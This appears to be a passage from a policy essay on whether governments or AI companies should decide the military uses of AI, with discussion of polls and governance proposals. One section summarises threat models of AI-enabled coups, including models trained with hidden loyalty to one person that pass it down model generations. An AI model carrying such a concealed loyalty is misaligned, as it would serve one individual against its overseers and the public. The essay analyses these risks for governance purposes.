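An elected government can also use a technology against the people who might vote it out. Amodei accepts that the Department makes military decisions but says AI can undermine democratic values in "a narrow set of cases", DW reports. Mass surveillance of citizens is a plausible example, because officials could use it against journalists and the opposition. This argument gives little support to Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons. That limit rested mainly on Claude's unreliability, and a buyer may reasonably want to judge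 reliability for itself.

### Refusal as a check on abuse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could slowly erode human influence, argues that states have stayed responsive to citizens partly because they need their labour, taxes and military service. It suggests that this need may matter even more than elections. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and clerks can refuse to draw up a list of names. If AI takes over their work, the companies that build it may be among the few left who can refuse a government's orders.

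Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar see danger on both sides. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), their report for a research group, describes three ways in which AI could help a few people seize power:

- A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only him. In one scenario, developers train military robots to follow both the law and the president but never settle which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders.
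- The head of an AI company has its systems build a new generation that is secretly loyal to him. That generation builds the next one the same way, until the army buys a model with the hidden loyalty.
- A few executives or officials keep the best models to themselves and use them for hacking, strategy or weapons design.

All three dangers depend on AI far more capable than any that existed when the report was written, and the first two also depend on governments or armies adopting it. Still, the report gives a reason not to let either governments or developers have the final say. Full government control of developers would make the first danger worse, and leaving developers alone would do little about the second.

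One proposed remedy is for armies to buy AI from several independent companies. Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier has a 5 percent chance of hiding a secret loyalty in its models. An army with one supplier then has a 5 percent chance that all its systems are compromised. With three unconnected suppliers, that chance falls to one in 8,000, but the chance that at least one supplier is compromised rises to about 14 percent. Even one compromised supplier matters because, as Forethought notes, coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Armies that buy from several companies therefore also need audits for hidden loyalties and a limit on how many military systems any one person can command.

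A company's refusal is also a weaker check when the government has several suppliers, because it can turn to another, as it did when Anthropic refused. A sole supplier could stop an abuse by refusing, but it would be dangerously powerful itself. With five suppliers, no single company has that power.

In a related argument, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson say that liberty survives only in a narrow corridor between a "despotic Leviathan", a state strong enough to suppress society, and an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect rights. Bullock, Hammond and Krier explain in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) that the corridor is narrow because state and society both keep trying to expand their power, and new technology can suddenly favour one of them. AGI could let a government watch everyone, or give private groups abilities that the government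 cannot match.

On this view, a government should be able to stop a dangerous model but not to direct every developer. The theory is less helpful in a particular dispute because it doesn't measure how close a state is to being too weak or too powerful. Michael could say that he was resisting an absent Leviathan, and Amodei that he was resisting a despotic one. A large developer is also hard to classify as part of "society", because it may resist the state one year and sell it the means to watch everybody else the next.

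### Companies that shape the state

The democratic case for overruling a company rests on the assumption that officials speak for the public when they do so. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, argues that power is moving from governments to technology companies. It compares these companies to the East India Company, which in the early nineteenth century controlled half of global trade and had its own army. The essay concedes that today's companies lack such power, so the comparison is mostly rhetorical. Its better evidence is that by 2022 industry was releasing all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford's AI Index tracked, which leaves officials relying on companies to understand what they are supposed to regulate.

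Companies also supply governments with arguments. Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning to American officials in 2025 about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and thinks both companies and politicians use such fears to weaken oversight. People also move between industry and government. Michael was a Silicon Valley executive before he joined the Pentagon (Lazarus, 2026, *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official*). His background did not stop him from confronting a technology company, but Anthropic's rivals stood to gain from its exclusion, so a government that overrules one company may be helping others, even unintentionally. Industry influence also weakens the case for relying on companies to check government, since a company that wants contracts and light regulation has good reasons not to refuse the government's demands.

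### What Americans told pollsters

Four polls in early 2026 asked Americans about military access to AI: Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), for a technology think tank; The Economist/YouGov (2026); Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026); and a Data for Progress poll for Demand Progress, an advocacy group that opposes warrantless surveillance, published in *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026).

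| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, 25 February | 1,976 adults | May companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, or must they give the military full access? | May restrict 53%, full access 29% |
| Demand Progress, 6–8 March | 1,251 likely voters | Should the government be able to compel unrestricted access for military operations? | Should not 53% |
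| The Economist/YouGov, 6–9 March | 1,563 adult citizens | Should companies be able to restrict military use, or should the military use AI tools "any way it wants"? | Restrict 44%, any way it wants 25%, not sure 32% |
| Change Research, 8–12 March | 1,541 registered voters | What should happen if a company objects to some military uses? | Company decides 42%, compromise 23%, military may use it anyway 17% |

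Wiblin cites the YouGov result and asks whether it is democratic to deny people what they want. The polls weaken officials' claim to speak for the public on this point, but they are a weak substitute for a mandate. The Pentagon had asked for any *lawful* use, which might have been more popular than "any way it wants". In the Morning Consult poll, 56 percent had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Opinion also split by party, with Democrats favouring the companies by 64 percent to 10 and Republicans favouring the military by 47 to 24, according to YouGov (2026). Some respondents were probably judging Trump and Hegseth, and might answer differently under another president.

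People can support the limits companies set without trusting the companies. In Anthropic's own survey of about 52,000 people, only 15 percent trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74 percent of the 1,397 adults surveyed said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Yet 63 percent of registered voters in a January Fox News poll lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate it properly. When Morning Consult asked whom people trusted with decisions about AI, an independent scientific or ethics board came first with just 22 percent. The military and AI companies got 14 percent each, and a quarter of respondents were not sure.

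### Arrangements that rely on neither side

Rozenshtein wants Congress to decide. Congress could specify which AI systems the military may buy and under what conditions, what companies must or must not build into them, and what the public should learn about their use. A statute against AI-powered mass surveillance would bind every supplier and the next president, while Anthropic's terms covered only Claude. But Congress might not pass one, and vague wording would return the decision to the officials the statute was meant to restrain. Congress might also authorise the very uses that Anthropic opposes. Anthropic could still decline to sell, but it could no longer say that the law lagged behind the technology.

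An independent licensing body would be closer to the expert board that came first in the Morning Consult poll. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objects that regulators tend to end up protecting the companies they oversee. It cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who warned in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to equate the public's interest with that of existing companies. Kahn later worked at the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airlines' routes and prices, and concluded that only abolishing it would help consumers. A body that tested AI models for danger would have less reason to protect profits than one that set fares, but it would still need developers' knowledge and cooperation. It would also struggle to stay independent in the United States, because presidents may now fire the members of such agencies at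 will.

Public ownership would give the state a supplier that could not refuse on commercial grounds. Lazar and Pascal propose a publicly funded AI developer alongside the private ones. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) goes further, proposing to turn the two companies into national laboratories that answer to Congress if they fail financially. A public laboratory could make the government less dependent on any one company. But if it became the only leading developer, whoever controlled it would have the exclusive access that Forethought warns about.

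Forethought would divide authority instead. Developers would share their most capable models with several independent institutions, the legislature would build up its own technical staff, and the government would avoid a single central project unless it needed one to reduce other risks. This requires less trust in any one official or executive, but every additional institution with access is another target for spies, and officials who must agree with one another will act more slowly in an emergency.

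Dividing authority also allows different rules for stopping a company and for compelling it. An agency could block a dangerous release for a few days on its own, but need a court's approval to extend the ban. Forcing a company to supply a model for a use it rejects could require a specific act of Congress and proof that no other supplier could meet the need. Under those rules, Lutnick could have suspended Fable for a weekend, but Hegseth could not have used the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic drop its two limits.
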